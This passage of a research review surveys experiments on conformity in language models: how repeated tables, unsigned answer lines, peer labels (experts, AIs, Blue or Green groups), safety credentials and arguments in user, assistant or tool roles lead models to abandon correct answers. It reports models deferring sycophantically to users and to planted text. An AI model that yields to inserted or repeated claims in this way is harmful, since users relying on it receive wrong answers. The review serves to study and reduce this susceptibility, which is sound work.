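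With one table on each side, most models trusted governments most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. The researchers next gave the social media side an advantage in one of three ways, while a government source backed the other fact:

- Two different users each had a copy of the same table. The preference moved by an average of 33.9 percentage points towards the users.
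- One user's table appeared twice. The preference moved by 30.0 points.
- A single table carried the names of two users. The preference moved by 6.2 points.

In the first two cases every model came to favor the social media side, but in the last they kept to the government source. A second copy of the text therefore counted for about five times as much as a second source. A model that reasoned well about evidence would have done the opposite, because the same user reposting the same table adds no information.

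Tables without a source produced the same pattern. Most models preferred a repeated table with no source to a sourced table that appeared once, and repetition had its strongest effect when neither side had a source. Among tests of models above 9 billion parameters, this is the closest to Hu and Qu's no-source condition, but the model chooses between two claims in the prompt rather than deciding whether to give up a prior belief.

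A small change in log-odds changes the probability most when a model has no prior opinion, because its log-odds start near zero. A rise of 30 percentage points from the middle of the scale is an increase of roughly 1.2 to 1.4 in log-odds. A model that is 90% sure of its answer needs a log-odds change of 2.2 to switch, so a single extra copy with that effect would not be enough.

Schuster and colleagues then told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." In the Qwen models, this reduced the influence of a table repeated by one user more than that of a table given by two users who agreed. A process that only counts occurrences could not distinguish those cases, so some of the repetition effect must depend on a part of the model that responds to meaning. The instruction did not fully restore the preference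 for credible sources, and further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same probabilities with a repeated table as the original model gave without one. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the repetition effect by 78% to 79%.

Repetition can also raise a model's rating of a statement when there is no answer to copy. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, had four models scroll through a simulated social media feed in which one statement appeared five times, then rate that statement and some new ones from 1 to 7. The feed contained no ratings, so copying from it could not raise a model's ratings. Gemma-3-4B rated repeated statements as truer, which resembles the illusory truth effect in people. Qwen2.5-7B rated them higher on everything, including how interesting and important they were,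 so the effect was not specific to truth. Llama-3.1-8B raised its truth ratings slightly and lowered others, and GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change. If models generally took repetition as evidence, all four should have raised only their truth ratings.

### The evidence reading

If models count each repeated line as independent evidence, as Hu and Qu suggest, most of the effect is informational in Deutsch and Gerard's terms. Hu and Qu's probability data allow a rough check. Across all the harmful revisions, the correct answer started with an average probability of 0.90, while the promoted wrong answer started at 0.06 and gained 0.79. For a question with those values, the odds go from 15 to 1 against the wrong answer to at least 5.7 to 1 in its favor, so the inserted text multiplied them by at least 85. Six independent sources that are each right 68% of the time on a two-option question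 would justify a change that large. A single source would have to be right almost 99% of the time.

So the hypothesis is plausible for six lines if the models count each line separately. It cannot explain why a single unsigned line overturned 91.6% of correct answers, because there are no repetitions to add up. To outweigh odds of 15 to 1, a model would have to treat that line as at least 94% reliable without any indication of who wrote it. The effect should be weakest when the model had given its first answer a probability above 0.99, but the no-source lines still overturned 52% to 70% of those answers. If these changes are inferences, they give unsigned text far too much weight, unless the option probabilities overstate how firmly the models held their answers.

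Asking the models did not help settle the matter. When Hu and Qu asked them to explain the no-source switches, 95% of the replies argued from the content of the question. Only 1.4% mentioned reconsidering, and 2.9% referred to other people, although there were none.

### Who might have written the bare line

Sycophancy remains possible if the models took the unsigned lines for the user's opinion. Hu and Qu's layout makes this plausible, because the lines came between the model's first answer and the repeated question, where an instruct model normally finds the user's words. A model might also have taken the line for an answer key supplied by whoever wrote the prompt, in which case switching would be reasonable.

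Hu and Qu reply that the bare lines do not implicitly introduce a speaker, because they were about as effective as lines from an expert or a reference. That doesn't follow, since a line that the model took for an answer key would be just as effective as an expert's. The documents are a better reply, because a line inside a retrieved reference or an unknown webpage is clearly not the user's opinion, and these lines overturned more correct answers than the bare lines did. This shows that a large effect does not require the answer to be the user's opinion, but it leaves open how the models interpreted the bare lines.

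Some of the odder results make sense if the models did read an unsigned line as authoritative. Attributing the line to "Person 1" would then turn an official answer into one person's opinion, which would explain why the label lowered the average rate. An answer key also gives each answer only once, so six identical lines would look less like an answer key. However, the label lowered the rate only in Mistral and the three Qwen models, and raised it in Llama and Gemma.

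Results from newer models make deference to the user a plausible explanation. Shapira and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. If small models do the same, they would follow an unattributed line that they take to be the user's more often than a line from a stranger identified by number.

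Kumar and Chopra (2026) describe a method for checking this in *Authority Bias in Language Models*. They compared a wrong answer from a "verified source" with the same answer from a user who claimed expertise, and looked for the direction in the model's internal state that corresponded to each. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the source direction lowered agreement with the source by 69.6 points and with the user by 16.8. Removing the user direction lowered agreement with the source by 10.8 points and with the user by 41.6. GPT-OSS-20B and OLMo-3.1-32B showed a similar separation. Kumar and Chopra did not test a bare "The answer is B", but applying the same two removals to that line would indicate whether a model handles it more like a user's claim or more like a document.

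### Larger models

The largest model Hu and Qu tested has 9 billion parameters, and their results don't clearly predict how larger models would behave. The no-source rate rose with size among the Qwen models, from 62.1% to 91.8%, but Gemma-2-9B, the largest of the six models, had the lowest rate at 42.0%. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the no-source condition on a frontier model. Several studies have inserted a wrong answer with a source attached, which at least shows whether larger models still conform.

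In Kumar and Chopra's tests, seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, abandoned between 45% and 88% of their correct trivia answers when a verified source gave a wrong one. The eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers. In the five open models, which have 20 to 32 billion parameters, the verified source always had the largest effect and a hedged suggestion the smallest, although both named the same answer. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a user's suggestion 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 21%, counting corrections of wrong answers as well as harmful changes.

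Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, come closest to testing copying in larger models. They added one sentence to multiple-choice questions in five languages and counted how often a correct answer changed to the wrong option named in that sentence, a stricter measure than the harmful revision rate. A claim that most people had chosen the option changed 9.1% of GPT-5.4's correct answers, 12.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, 9.1% of Gemma-4-31B's and 20.4% of Qwen3-32B's. These rates are far below the 57.4% that Hu and Qu measured with numbered persons, but the prompts differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to model size. Ravikiran and Vohra used one sentence instead of six lines, and a random wrong option instead of the model's second choice.

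They also varied the stated accuracy of an anonymous source but kept the wrong option it named the same. When the source was described as right 20% of the time, Gemma-4-31B followed it on 1.3% of the questions it had answered correctly. At 90%, it followed the source on 58.6%. The option's letter appeared equally often in both prompts, so its presence alone changed almost none of Gemma's answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also followed the source more often at the higher figure, rising from 2.6% to 20.3%, while GPT-5.4 changed little, from 7.4% to 9.6%. Qwen3-32B followed the source 27.3% of the time at the lower accuracy and 25.9% at the higher. This is consistent with copying, but also with ignoring the stated accuracy for some other reason.

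## Labelling peers as humans, AIs, experts or group members

Another way to test why models conform is to change only how the prompt describes the peers. They give the same answer the same number of times, but one version calls them experts and another calls them AI assistants or members of a group called Blue. If the model is copying, its answers should shift by the same amount in every version, whereas under inference or sycophancy the shift could depend on the label.

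In Hu and Qu's experiments, only the expert panel label clearly raised conformity above the no-source rate. Two 2026 studies compared human peers with AI peers and seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

### Friends, experts and other LLMs

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) put yes-or-no questions to Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. They took 300 questions each from BoolQ (reading comprehension), StrategyQA (questions that need several steps of reasoning) and ETHICS (moral judgments). After the question, the prompt included one sentence giving a group's answer, such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO." The group consisted of one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other LLMs. For each question, they chose at random whether the group was right.

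Bajaj and Tiganj define "harmful conformity" as the share of questions on which a model gave the group's answer when that answer was wrong. Unlike the harmful revision rate, it includes questions the model would have missed anyway. In a second experiment, they looked at whether a model that changed its original answer followed a human or an LLM when the two gave opposite answers.

| Questions | Agreed with nine wrong experts | Agreed with nine wrong LLMs | Changes that followed an expert over an LLM | Changes that followed a friend over an LLM |
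|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 36.5% | 16.0% | 91.2% | 39.8% |
| StrategyQA | 39.0% | 15.5% | 94.7% | 37.9% |
| ETHICS | 63.9% | 38.7% | 81.3% | 27.9% |

Without any group in the prompt, the models missed 10% to 12% of the BoolQ questions. Nine wrong peers therefore added about 5 points of error when labelled as LLMs and about 25 when labelled as experts. The friend label had almost the same effect as the LLM label, within two points on every set of questions. In a regression over all the tasks, the expert label multiplied the odds of agreeing with the group by about 2.7 compared with the LLM label, and the friend label made no reliable difference (p = 0.27).

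The models rarely changed their answers in the second experiment. When the prompt included an expert and an LLM, they changed 7% of their answers on BoolQ and StrategyQA and 13% on ETHICS. When it included a friend and an LLM, they changed about 4% and 10%. Most of these changes followed the expert in the first case and the LLM in the second. In the example prompt that Bajaj and Tiganj published, the human's answer comes before the LLM's, and they do not report reversing the order. A tendency to follow the most recent answer could explain some of the preference for an LLM over a friend, but not the preference for an expert over an LLM.

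Bajaj and Tiganj also measured Llama 3.3 70B's log-odds on BoolQ. Nine experts moved them towards a wrong answer by 7.97, nine LLMs by 3.70 and nine friends by 2.31. So this model gave LLMs more weight than friends, although the two labels produced similar numbers of errors across the four models. Llama also favoured the LLM over the friend in the conflict experiment. When the friend was right and the LLM wrong, the log-odds moved 2.48 away from the friend's answer, and when the friend was wrong they moved 0.09 towards it. Averaging the two cancels any general loss of confidence and leaves a shift of about 1.2 towards the LLM's answer.

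These shifts are small enough that they could be sound inferences. If the model treated the nine peers as independent, a shift of 7.97 would be right for experts who are each correct 71% of the time. The shifts for LLMs and friends would be right if each peer were correct 60% and 56% of the time, respectively. The experts in the experiment were correct only half the time, but a model given one question at a time cannot detect that.

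### AI peers, human peers and arbitrary groups

*LLMs Trust Their Own* tested 12 open instruct models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on nine tasks, including a text version of Asch's line-judgment task, science questions and logic puzzles. Each model first answered alone. Then, in a fresh prompt, it saw a question it had answered correctly, along with seven participants' answers, which were all the same wrong letter. The conformity rate counts only switches to that wrong letter, and it averaged 13.3% when the participants were unlabelled.

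The researchers assigned the model to a group in the instructions at the start of the prompt and labeled each peer's line with a group, as in "Participant 1 (AI assistant): C". They divided participants in three ways: AI assistants and humans, the model's own family (such as Llama) and GPT models, and an arbitrary Group Blue and Group Green, which the prompt did not explain. Social psychologists use such "minimal groups" because people favor their own group even when membership is meaningless.

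| Division | Peers from the model's group | Peers from the other group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% | 5.6 points |
| Own model family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 points |
| Group Blue and Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 points |

The models conformed significantly more to AI peers than to unlabelled ones (p = 0.0075). They conformed 1.4 points less to human peers than to unlabelled ones, which could easily be chance (p = 0.30). The evidence for a difference between AI and human peers is stronger, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.4 to 7.8 points. In the colour groups, the fall in conformity with Green peers (p = 0.0006) is much better established than the rise with Blue ones (p = 0.036), especially as the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. Assigning the models to Green instead of Blue changed the rates by less than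 one point, so the effect did not depend on the colour words.

People show the same pattern more strongly. In a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues, the template for this one, conformity was 32% without group labels, 58% when the majority came from the participant's own group and 8% when it came from another group.

Labelling peers as outsiders weakened their influence but did not necessarily make the models move away from them, although *LLMs Trust Their Own* calls the lower rate "divergence". The experiment used greedy decoding and started from questions the model had answered correctly, so repeating the original prompt would have changed almost no answers. The 4.2% rate with Green peers therefore means that they still attracted a few answers. Because the starting answers were all correct, the experiment cannot show whether the label ever reversed the peers' influence.

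### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Bajaj and Tiganj conclude that human experts matter more than other LLMs, whereas *LLMs Trust Their Own* reports that models follow AI peers more than human ones. The findings seem to conflict mainly because Bajaj and Tiganj's comparison confounds being human with being an expert. They tested human friends, human experts and LLMs of unstated ability, but no expert LLMs. Humans without expertise had no more influence than LLMs, so the gap of 20 to 25 points between experts and LLMs probably comes from the expertise. Their published example prompts refer to "domain experts" and don't include the word "human".

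The two sets of results are compatible if the experts are left out. Bajaj and Tiganj's models tended to follow an LLM over a friend when the two disagreed, and the 12 open models followed AI peers somewhat more often than they followed human participants.

Even that preference may have little to do with trusting AIs. *LLMs Trust Their Own* told each model that some participants were "AI assistants like you", so the AI label also made those peers members of the model's own group. Membership of Group Blue alone raised conformity by 3.1 points over the unlabelled rate, nearly as much as the 4.2 points for AI peers. When the peers were outsiders, the order was reversed, with 11.8% conformity to humans and 6.9% to GPT models. The researchers did not test this difference, and the two figures come from different prompts, but the results suggest that the models favored peers of their own kind rather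 than AIs in general.

The unlabelled condition is also hard to interpret. Its prompt introduced the task as a study with several participants, and study participants are people in most of the text that models are trained on. If the models treated the unlabelled peers as human, the human label added little information, and the 13.3% and 11.8% figures measure nearly the same thing. *LLMs Trust Their Own* offers this as one explanation for the small difference. The other is that training models to take people seriously offsets their usual tendency to give outsiders' answers less weight. A prompt that mentions both AI and human participants but leaves each line unlabelled would make a better baseline, because it would establish that either kind of peer was possible.

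Prompt format may matter too. Bajaj and Tiganj had the user report the group's answer in one sentence, while the 12 open models saw a list of individual answers. Neither study tested both formats, so nobody knows how much of the remaining difference comes from the format.

### Job titles and safety credentials

Qu and colleagues tested rank, another form of authority besides expertise, by giving some of their six simulated peers a job title drawn at random from "team leader", "research director", "senior expert", "department head" and "principal investigator". When the peers were divided, giving one of them a title raised the harmful revision rate by 5 points, to 20.6%, and lowered the beneficial revision rate by about 2 points, to 30.4%. When all six agreed on a wrong answer, one title raised the harmful rate by only about 2 points, to 65.0%. A single title therefore had a small effect compared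 with unanimity, which raised the harmful rate by 47 points.

In a further experiment, Qu and colleagues gave titles to between one and five of the six peers. The titled peers all gave one answer and the untitled peers all gave the opposite one. Going from one titled peer to five made models about 30 percentage points more likely to switch to the titled peers' answer when it was right, and 28 points more likely when it was wrong. Qu and colleagues attribute the rise to the titles, but each additional titled peer also added a vote, turning a minority of one against five into a majority of five against one. The answer's letter also appeared more often, so copying would also produce a rise. The experiment cannot show how much the titles contributed because it did not test the same splits among untitled peers.

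The titles also mix two kinds of authority. A senior expert is more likely to know the answer, while a department head has power over other people's careers but may know no more about geometry. The expert should have a larger effect if the model is inferring the answer from its peers, whereas the department head could have a larger effect if the model is being sycophantic. Reporting each title's effect separately would therefore be more useful than averaging over all five.

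*LLMs Trust Their Own* gave peers safety credentials instead, labelling them "safety-aligned" or "unaligned" in one version and "safety-audited" or "unaudited" in another. When the prompt did not mention the model's own status, conformity averaged 19.6% with credentialed peers and 6.2% with the others. A safety audit is weak evidence of whether a system knows chemistry, but a model could reasonably infer that an unaligned system might give false answers on purpose. The results are consistent with that inference, since conformity was 4.4% with unaligned peers and 8.0% with peers that merely lacked an audit.

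They also varied whether the model itself held the credential, which makes it possible to estimate the effects of credentials and group membership separately.

| Status of the model | Peers with the credential | Peers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Has the credential | 23.5% | 2.9% |
| Lacks the credential | 18.9% | 11.8% |

Averaged over the two rows, models conformed about 14 points more to peers with the credential than to peers without it. They conformed about 7 points more to peers who shared their status, credentialed or not, than to peers who did not. Models without the credential still followed credentialed peers more often than uncredentialed ones, even though the uncredentialed peers shared their status.

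### What the label effects rule out

Pure copying cannot explain these results. The prompts for Blue and Green peers contain the same wrong letter seven times, yet the models adopted it in 16.4% of cases with one label and 4.2% with the other. In Bajaj and Tiganj's study, larger groups had more influence even though the prompt stated the group's answer only once, whether the group had one member or nine, so repetition of the answer could not have caused the increase.

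Copying may still contribute part of the shift, with the label making it stronger or weaker. The copying rule also doesn't cover a broader kind of imitation. If every Blue participant in a text has answered C, a model that predicts text may predict C for the next Blue participant too. It would then conform without inference or sycophancy. *LLMs Trust Their Own* suggests a similar origin for the group effects, since training text contains many examples of people trusting insiders and doubting outsiders. A model that has learned this pattern is reproducing how people behave in groups, rather than repeating an answer because it is already in the prompt.

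Human and expert labels cannot separate inference from sycophancy. For example, nine experts moved Llama 3.3 70B's log-odds 5.7 further than nine friends did. The model may have treated each expert as 71% reliable and each friend as 56% reliable, or it may have given both groups the same reliability and put a higher value on agreeing with experts. Any mixture of the two would also fit. Bajaj and Tiganj leave open whether the models treat expertise as strong evidence or have learned to comply with cues about deference.

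In the prompt "I asked 9 domain experts", the speaker is the user, and a user who consults nine experts probably intends to believe them. A model could therefore follow the experts to please the user, without trying to please the experts. *LLMs Trust Their Own* presents its peers in a list, so nothing suggests that the user agrees with them.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* gives two reasons to doubt that sycophancy explains its results. First, human approval shaped these models, so a habit of pleasing should make them conform more to human peers, yet they conformed more to AI peers. This counts against the usual account of sycophancy, although the phrase "like you" makes the comparison less clean. Second, a wish to please gives a model no reason to follow Green peers less than unlabelled ones. This argument is weaker, because the model may value outsiders' approval less than that of unlabelled peers.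 Developers' published guidance does little to settle the matter because, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own*, it covers whose instructions a model should follow but not how much weight to give another AI's answer.

The colour-group result is hard to explain as inference. A peer's assignment to Green is unrelated to its knowledge of science, so sound inference would produce no gap between the groups, but the observed gap was the largest of the three. A loss of independence can't explain the gap either, since all seven peers share a colour in both versions. The model-family result is also hard to explain as inference. It would be reasonable for a small Llama or Gemma model to treat GPT models as more capable than its own family, but the models followed GPT peers less.

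Someone who favours the inference explanation could reply that people rarely mention groups in a prompt unless the groups matter. But the model would still have to assume that its own group is more accurate, and nothing in the prompt supports that. The assumption may also be superficial, because the gap between Blue and Green shrank to 3.2 points when the models reasoned before answering.

### Stating each peer's track record

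Telling the model how accurate each peer has been would make the effects of labels easier to interpret. Relatedly, Qu and colleagues recommend that developers weight agents by their past reliability rather than by their titles.

*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduces KAIROS, a benchmark that gives peers a history. The model sees four earlier rounds of a quiz and then a new question, which three to six peers have already answered. The peers' "trust level" is the share of earlier rounds in which they gave the same answer as the model, whether or not that answer was correct, and it is set at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

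The history did affect the models. In Qwen2.5-14B, when peers chose the wrong option that the model found most plausible, the harmful revision rate (100% minus the "resistance" that Song and colleagues measure) rose from 32.5% at a trust level of 0% to 46.0% at 100%. When peers gave the right answer to a question the model had missed, the beneficial revision rate also rose with trust, from 67.1% to 72.5%.

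Inference can explain this, because past agreement is a rough sign of accuracy. Qwen2.5-14B answered about 64% of the benchmark's questions correctly on its own. If the earlier questions were about as hard, peers who always agreed with it were right about 64% of the time, and peers who never agreed were right at most 36% of the time. But a model that seeks approval may also favour peers who have always agreed with it. And after a text in which the model and its peers have given matching answers four times in a row, a text predictor would tend to continue the pattern with a fifth match. All three accounts predict the effect of trust in KAIROS, so the benchmark shows that models respond to a peer's history but not why they do.

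A better test would combine the labels with stated accuracy, which Shapira and colleagues and Ravikiran and Vohra gave for single sources. Suppose the prompt says that nine friends, or nine domain experts, have each been right on 60% of 500 similar yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, inference should shift the log-odds by about 3.6 with either label. The difference of 5.7 between experts and friends in Llama 3.3 70B should then disappear if it came only from beliefs about accuracy. Any remaining difference would have another cause, such as the value of approval or a learned habit of deferring to experts.

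The same method could be used with Blue and Green peers to show whether models had assumed that their own group was more accurate. The stated record has to be long, because after only four earlier rounds there would still be good reason to trust the expert label. It also has to vary, say between 50% and 90%, to check that the model uses the number. In Ravikiran and Vohra's experiment, Qwen3-32B followed a source about as often when its stated accuracy was 20% as when it was 90%, so equal records might not change how it treats the labels. None of the label studies above included such a condition, though Bajaj and Tiganj recommend that future experiments use sources whose reliability models can learn.

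## Giving peers bare answers or full arguments

A model can check the reasons in an argument, whereas a label only identifies the speaker. If the model is inferring, a good argument should move it further than a bare answer would, and a bad argument should move it less. If it is copying or being sycophantic, the quality of the reasons should make no difference.

Comparing bare answers with good arguments is a weak test, because an argument also makes the prompt longer and often repeats the answer. Comparing good arguments with bad ones is more informative, because bad arguments share both of these features.

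### Strong and weak arguments for the same wrong answer

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) made this comparison in *Not Just RLHF*, as part of a study of whether base models also give in to peers. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 400 MMLU questions about history, government and philosophy. Answering alone, the model gave the correct answer to each question a probability above 0.8. For each question they chose one wrong answer, and three other models (Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) wrote short arguments for it. They asked the models for a very persuasive explanation in the strong version and for "very very weak, almost nonsensical, irrational reasoning" in the weak version.

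In the main prompt, three named peer models each give the wrong answer and an argument for it, followed by a closing line stating that all three agree. Other versions present the arguments as unlabelled "perspectives", leave out the closing line, or move the arguments into messages with the assistant or tool role.

Kumarappan and Mujoo report "yield", the share of questions on which the model's internal state is closer to the typical state for the wrong answer than to the typical state for the correct one. They end the prompt with "The correct answer is (" and measure the state at layer 25 of 32. Yield is therefore not quite a harmful revision rate.

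| How the arguments appear | Yield, strong arguments | Yield, weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Named peers, consensus line | 75.75% | 30.25% |
| Unlabelled perspectives, consensus line | 81.0% | 45.5% |
| Unlabelled perspectives, no consensus line | 35.75% | 10.25% |
| Assistant role, consensus line | 97.75% | 93.0% |
| Assistant role, no consensus line | 70.25% | 46.0% |
| Tool role, consensus line | 98.0% | 99.75% |
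| Tool role, no consensus line | 81.25% | 75.25% |

When peers were named, weak arguments lowered yield by 45.5 points, even though every peer still gave the same wrong letter. Neither pure copying nor a simple wish to agree would predict this drop.

If models conform by inference, a bad argument should also sway them less than no argument, but the evidence for this is less clear. A prompt with no arguments, only the claim that three models agreed on the wrong answer, also gave a yield of 30.25%, so the weak arguments neither increased nor reduced the effect of the bare claim. The two prompts don't match perfectly, because the one with weak arguments also had each peer state the answer separately.

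Some of the 45.5 points may come from tone. Under the instructions for weak arguments, the peers had to assume that the answer "might be" the wrong one, so their arguments may have sounded hesitant. Zhu and colleagues had found that hesitant peers had less influence on Llama 3.

Strong arguments also had more effect than weak ones on the other three models that Kumarappan and Mujoo tested with named peers. Yield was 87.2% with strong arguments and 71.3% with weak ones in Mistral-7B, 15.2% and 8.3% in Gemma-2-9B, and 8.3% and 1.6% in Qwen2.5-7B. The low figures for Qwen are surprising, because in Qu and colleagues' experiment the same model abandoned nearly all of its correct answers after seeing six bare letters. The two studies differ in the questions, the number of peers, the measure and whether the model saw its first answer, so a model's rate in one format is a poor guide to its rate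 in another.

### The line saying that everyone agrees

With strong arguments, adding the closing line to the unlabelled perspectives raised yield from 35.75% to 81.0%. The unlabelled perspectives also lack the opening statement "The answer is B", so the closing line may be the first place where the prompt names the answer outright. When Kumarappan and Mujoo replaced the closing line with "The correct answer is B", which mentions no agreement, yield was still 69.75%. Stating the answer therefore accounts for about 34 of the 45 points, and the claim of agreement for about 11. Kumarappan and Mujoo, however, conclude that the asserted consensus mainly explains the peers' effect.

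The wording of the line mattered too. "3 out of 3 sources" gave a yield of 82.25%, "100 out of 100 sources" gave 64.75%, and "Another AI model said" gave 40.25%. Each line contains the letter once, so the copying rule predicts equal yields. A reader who weighs evidence would doubt a claim about 100 sources after seeing three, and would give one extra model little weight. But sound inference doesn't fully explain these results, because the impossible "4 out of 3 sources" still gave 54.5%, well above the yield with no closing line.

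Copying is a plausible explanation for another of their results. With no perspectives in the prompt, the sentence "The correct answer is B" gave a yield of 64.0%, more than twice that of "Three models agree the answer is B". The prompt then ended with "The correct answer is (", which repeats the first sentence almost word for word. Induction heads respond to this kind of match. Kumarappan and Mujoo also ran their main prompts without this ending, but they had fitted their measure to prompts that included it, and without the ending the measure gave nearly the same yield for every version.

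### Arguments in the assistant and tool roles

When the arguments had the assistant role, as if the model had written them itself, the model yielded to weak arguments less often than to strong ones, by only 4.75 points with the consensus line but by 24.25 points without it. The smaller gap is mostly a ceiling effect, since strong arguments multiplied the odds of yielding by similar factors with the line (3.3) and without it (2.8). The model was less sensitive to quality here than when named peers gave the arguments in a user message, where the factor was 7.2.

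In the tool role, argument quality seems to have mattered little. Weak arguments had slightly more effect than strong ones with the consensus line and slightly less without it, and in the second case the confidence intervals overlap. However, the published tool prompt ends with the question "Based on their analysis, what is your answer?" A model could reasonably take that as a request to report the panel's conclusion, and then the quality of the arguments would not matter.

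In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a model gives extra weight to text it takes for its own. In debates among three copies of a model, they swapped the text labelled as the model's own previous answer with the text labelled as a peer's. Labelling a response as the model's own shifted the log-odds towards that response by 0.75 in Qwen3.5-9B, 1.09 in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.30 in Gemma-4-E4B. Changing the response's position in the prompt shifted the log-odds by 0.03 or less.

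Copying cannot explain that shift, because the words were identical. Sycophancy cannot explain it either, because the model has no peer to please when it agrees with itself. Inference could explain it only if the model treated its own answers as more reliable than its peers' answers. A learned habit of staying consistent with earlier replies is at least as plausible, and would also help explain the high yields in the assistant role.

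### A dissenter with and without reasons

Kumarappan and Mujoo also had one of the three peers support the correct answer. This peer's message contained a strong argument, a weak argument, or only a statement that it disagreed with the other models and that the answer was A.

| Dissenter's message | Yield, user message | Yield, assistant role | Yield, tool role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong argument | 5.25% | 24.5% | 44.25% |
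| Weak argument | 13.75% | 44.25% | 67.5% |
| Bare answer | 13.25% | 34.75% | 55.25% |

In the user message, three wrong peers produced a yield of 75.75%. A dissenter's bare answer lowered it by 62.5 points, and a strong argument lowered it by 70.5. Across the three roles, the bare answer had 80% to 90% of the argued answer's effect. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that the model responds mainly to which answer the dissenter supports and only slightly to the reasons.

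Inference could explain both this result and the large effect of strong arguments for wrong answers, though the two seem to conflict. The model already favored the correct answer, so a reason for it added little new information, whereas a wrong answer needed more support. Copying could also explain why the bare answer worked, since the dissenter replaces one occurrence of the wrong letter with the right one.

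The effect of weak arguments is harder to explain by copying. A dissenter who argued badly for the correct answer helped it less than one who gave no argument, by 9.5 points in the assistant role and 12.25 points in the tool role. Of the three explanations, only inference predicts that a bad argument will count against the answer it supports. But the message without an argument also stated that the dissenter disagreed with the others, which may have drawn attention to the split.

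A bare correct answer is not always so effective. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, where seven peers gave only letters, replacing one wrong peer with a correct one barely changed average conformity, which was 13.3% without the correct peer and 14.1% with it (p = 0.45). That ally faced six opponents rather than two and did not say it disagreed. Part of the dissenter's success in the other study may also come from the consensus line, which would be false once a peer disagrees. Removing the line with no dissenter present had lowered yield to 70.25% in the assistant role, so the line alone could not explain a fall to 34.75%.

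### Answers and reasons in debates

In a multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's responses and answer again, so the models write the arguments themselves. Batra and colleagues showed each agent its peers' full responses, only their final-answer lines, everything except those lines, or nothing. In Qwen3.5-9B, the answers alone moved the log-odds towards a disagreeing peer by 0.59, and the reasoning alone by 1.31. Reasoning therefore made up 69% of the combined effect, compared with 60% in Gemma.

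The full responses moved Qwen's log-odds by about 1.95, almost exactly the sum of the two parts. That is not quite enough to change the answer of a model that is 90% sure. The 1.31 shift from responses with only the final line removed may include some copying, because an argument can state its conclusion earlier.

Agents that had an argument to assess were still influenced by its source. In single-peer prompts, Batra and colleagues described the peer as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. Changing the record from poor to strong moved the log-odds by 0.56 in Qwen, 0.88 in Llama and 1.91 in Gemma. Changing the peer's status moved them by 0.08, 0.01 and 0.79. This is close to the test that the label studies lacked, although it described the record in words rather than numbers. The small effect of status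 in Qwen and Llama suggests that a title alone has little influence on these two models.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, studied whether seeing their peers' reasons helps agents choose the right answer. They ran five agents, all copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 1,040 MMLU-Pro questions on which the agents had disagreed. The agents changed 37.0% of their answers when only asked to reconsider, 46.9% when they saw their peers' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the reasons.

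Adding reasons increased good and bad changes by about the same amount. After adjustment for how many peers supported the agent's own answer, correct agents switched to a wrong answer about 24% of the time without reasons and 32% with them. Wrong agents switched to an available correct answer 33% of the time without reasons and 40% with them. In 487 cases, an agent changed its answer only after seeing the reasons. Of these changes, 146 corrected an error, 166 introduced one, and 175 replaced one wrong answer with another.

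Across all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was right 77.35% of the time after the agents had read one another's reasons. It was right equally often after they had only reconsidered their own answers, which took far fewer tokens. The agents found the arguments persuasive but could not tell the sound ones from the unsound. They may still have been inferring, because an argument written by a copy of the same model probably contains mistakes that the reader would make too. Rating the arguments separately would help to check this. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the soundness of each agent's reasoning from 1 to 4, then counted how often agents followed the arguments rated 3 or 4.

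In a more controlled experiment, Hao and colleagues assigned a model a correct first answer and showed it one peer with a fixed wrong answer. The peer gave the answer alone or with an assertion that it was correct, general text that did nothing to solve the problem, or a plausible but wrong rationale for that question.

| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
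| Bare answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Assertion that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Specific wrong rationale | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

All three models adopted the wrong answer most often when it came with a specific rationale. Length may explain some of this effect. The general text, which added about 130 tokens with no useful content, only partly controls for length because the specific rationales were about 100 tokens longer still. The general text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the answer, as if the appearance of reasoning were persuasive. It made DeepSeek less likely to, as we would expect if it were using inference, since the argument was empty. The adoption rates are not typical, because the researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead.

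### Asking the tested model to reason

A researcher can leave the peers' messages alone and ask the tested model to reason before it answers. *LLMs Trust Their Own* replaced the instruction to "Respond with ONLY" the answer with a request for an explanation followed by the answer, while the peers still gave bare letters. Average conformity across the 12 models fell from 13.3% to 6.7% (p = 0.0019).

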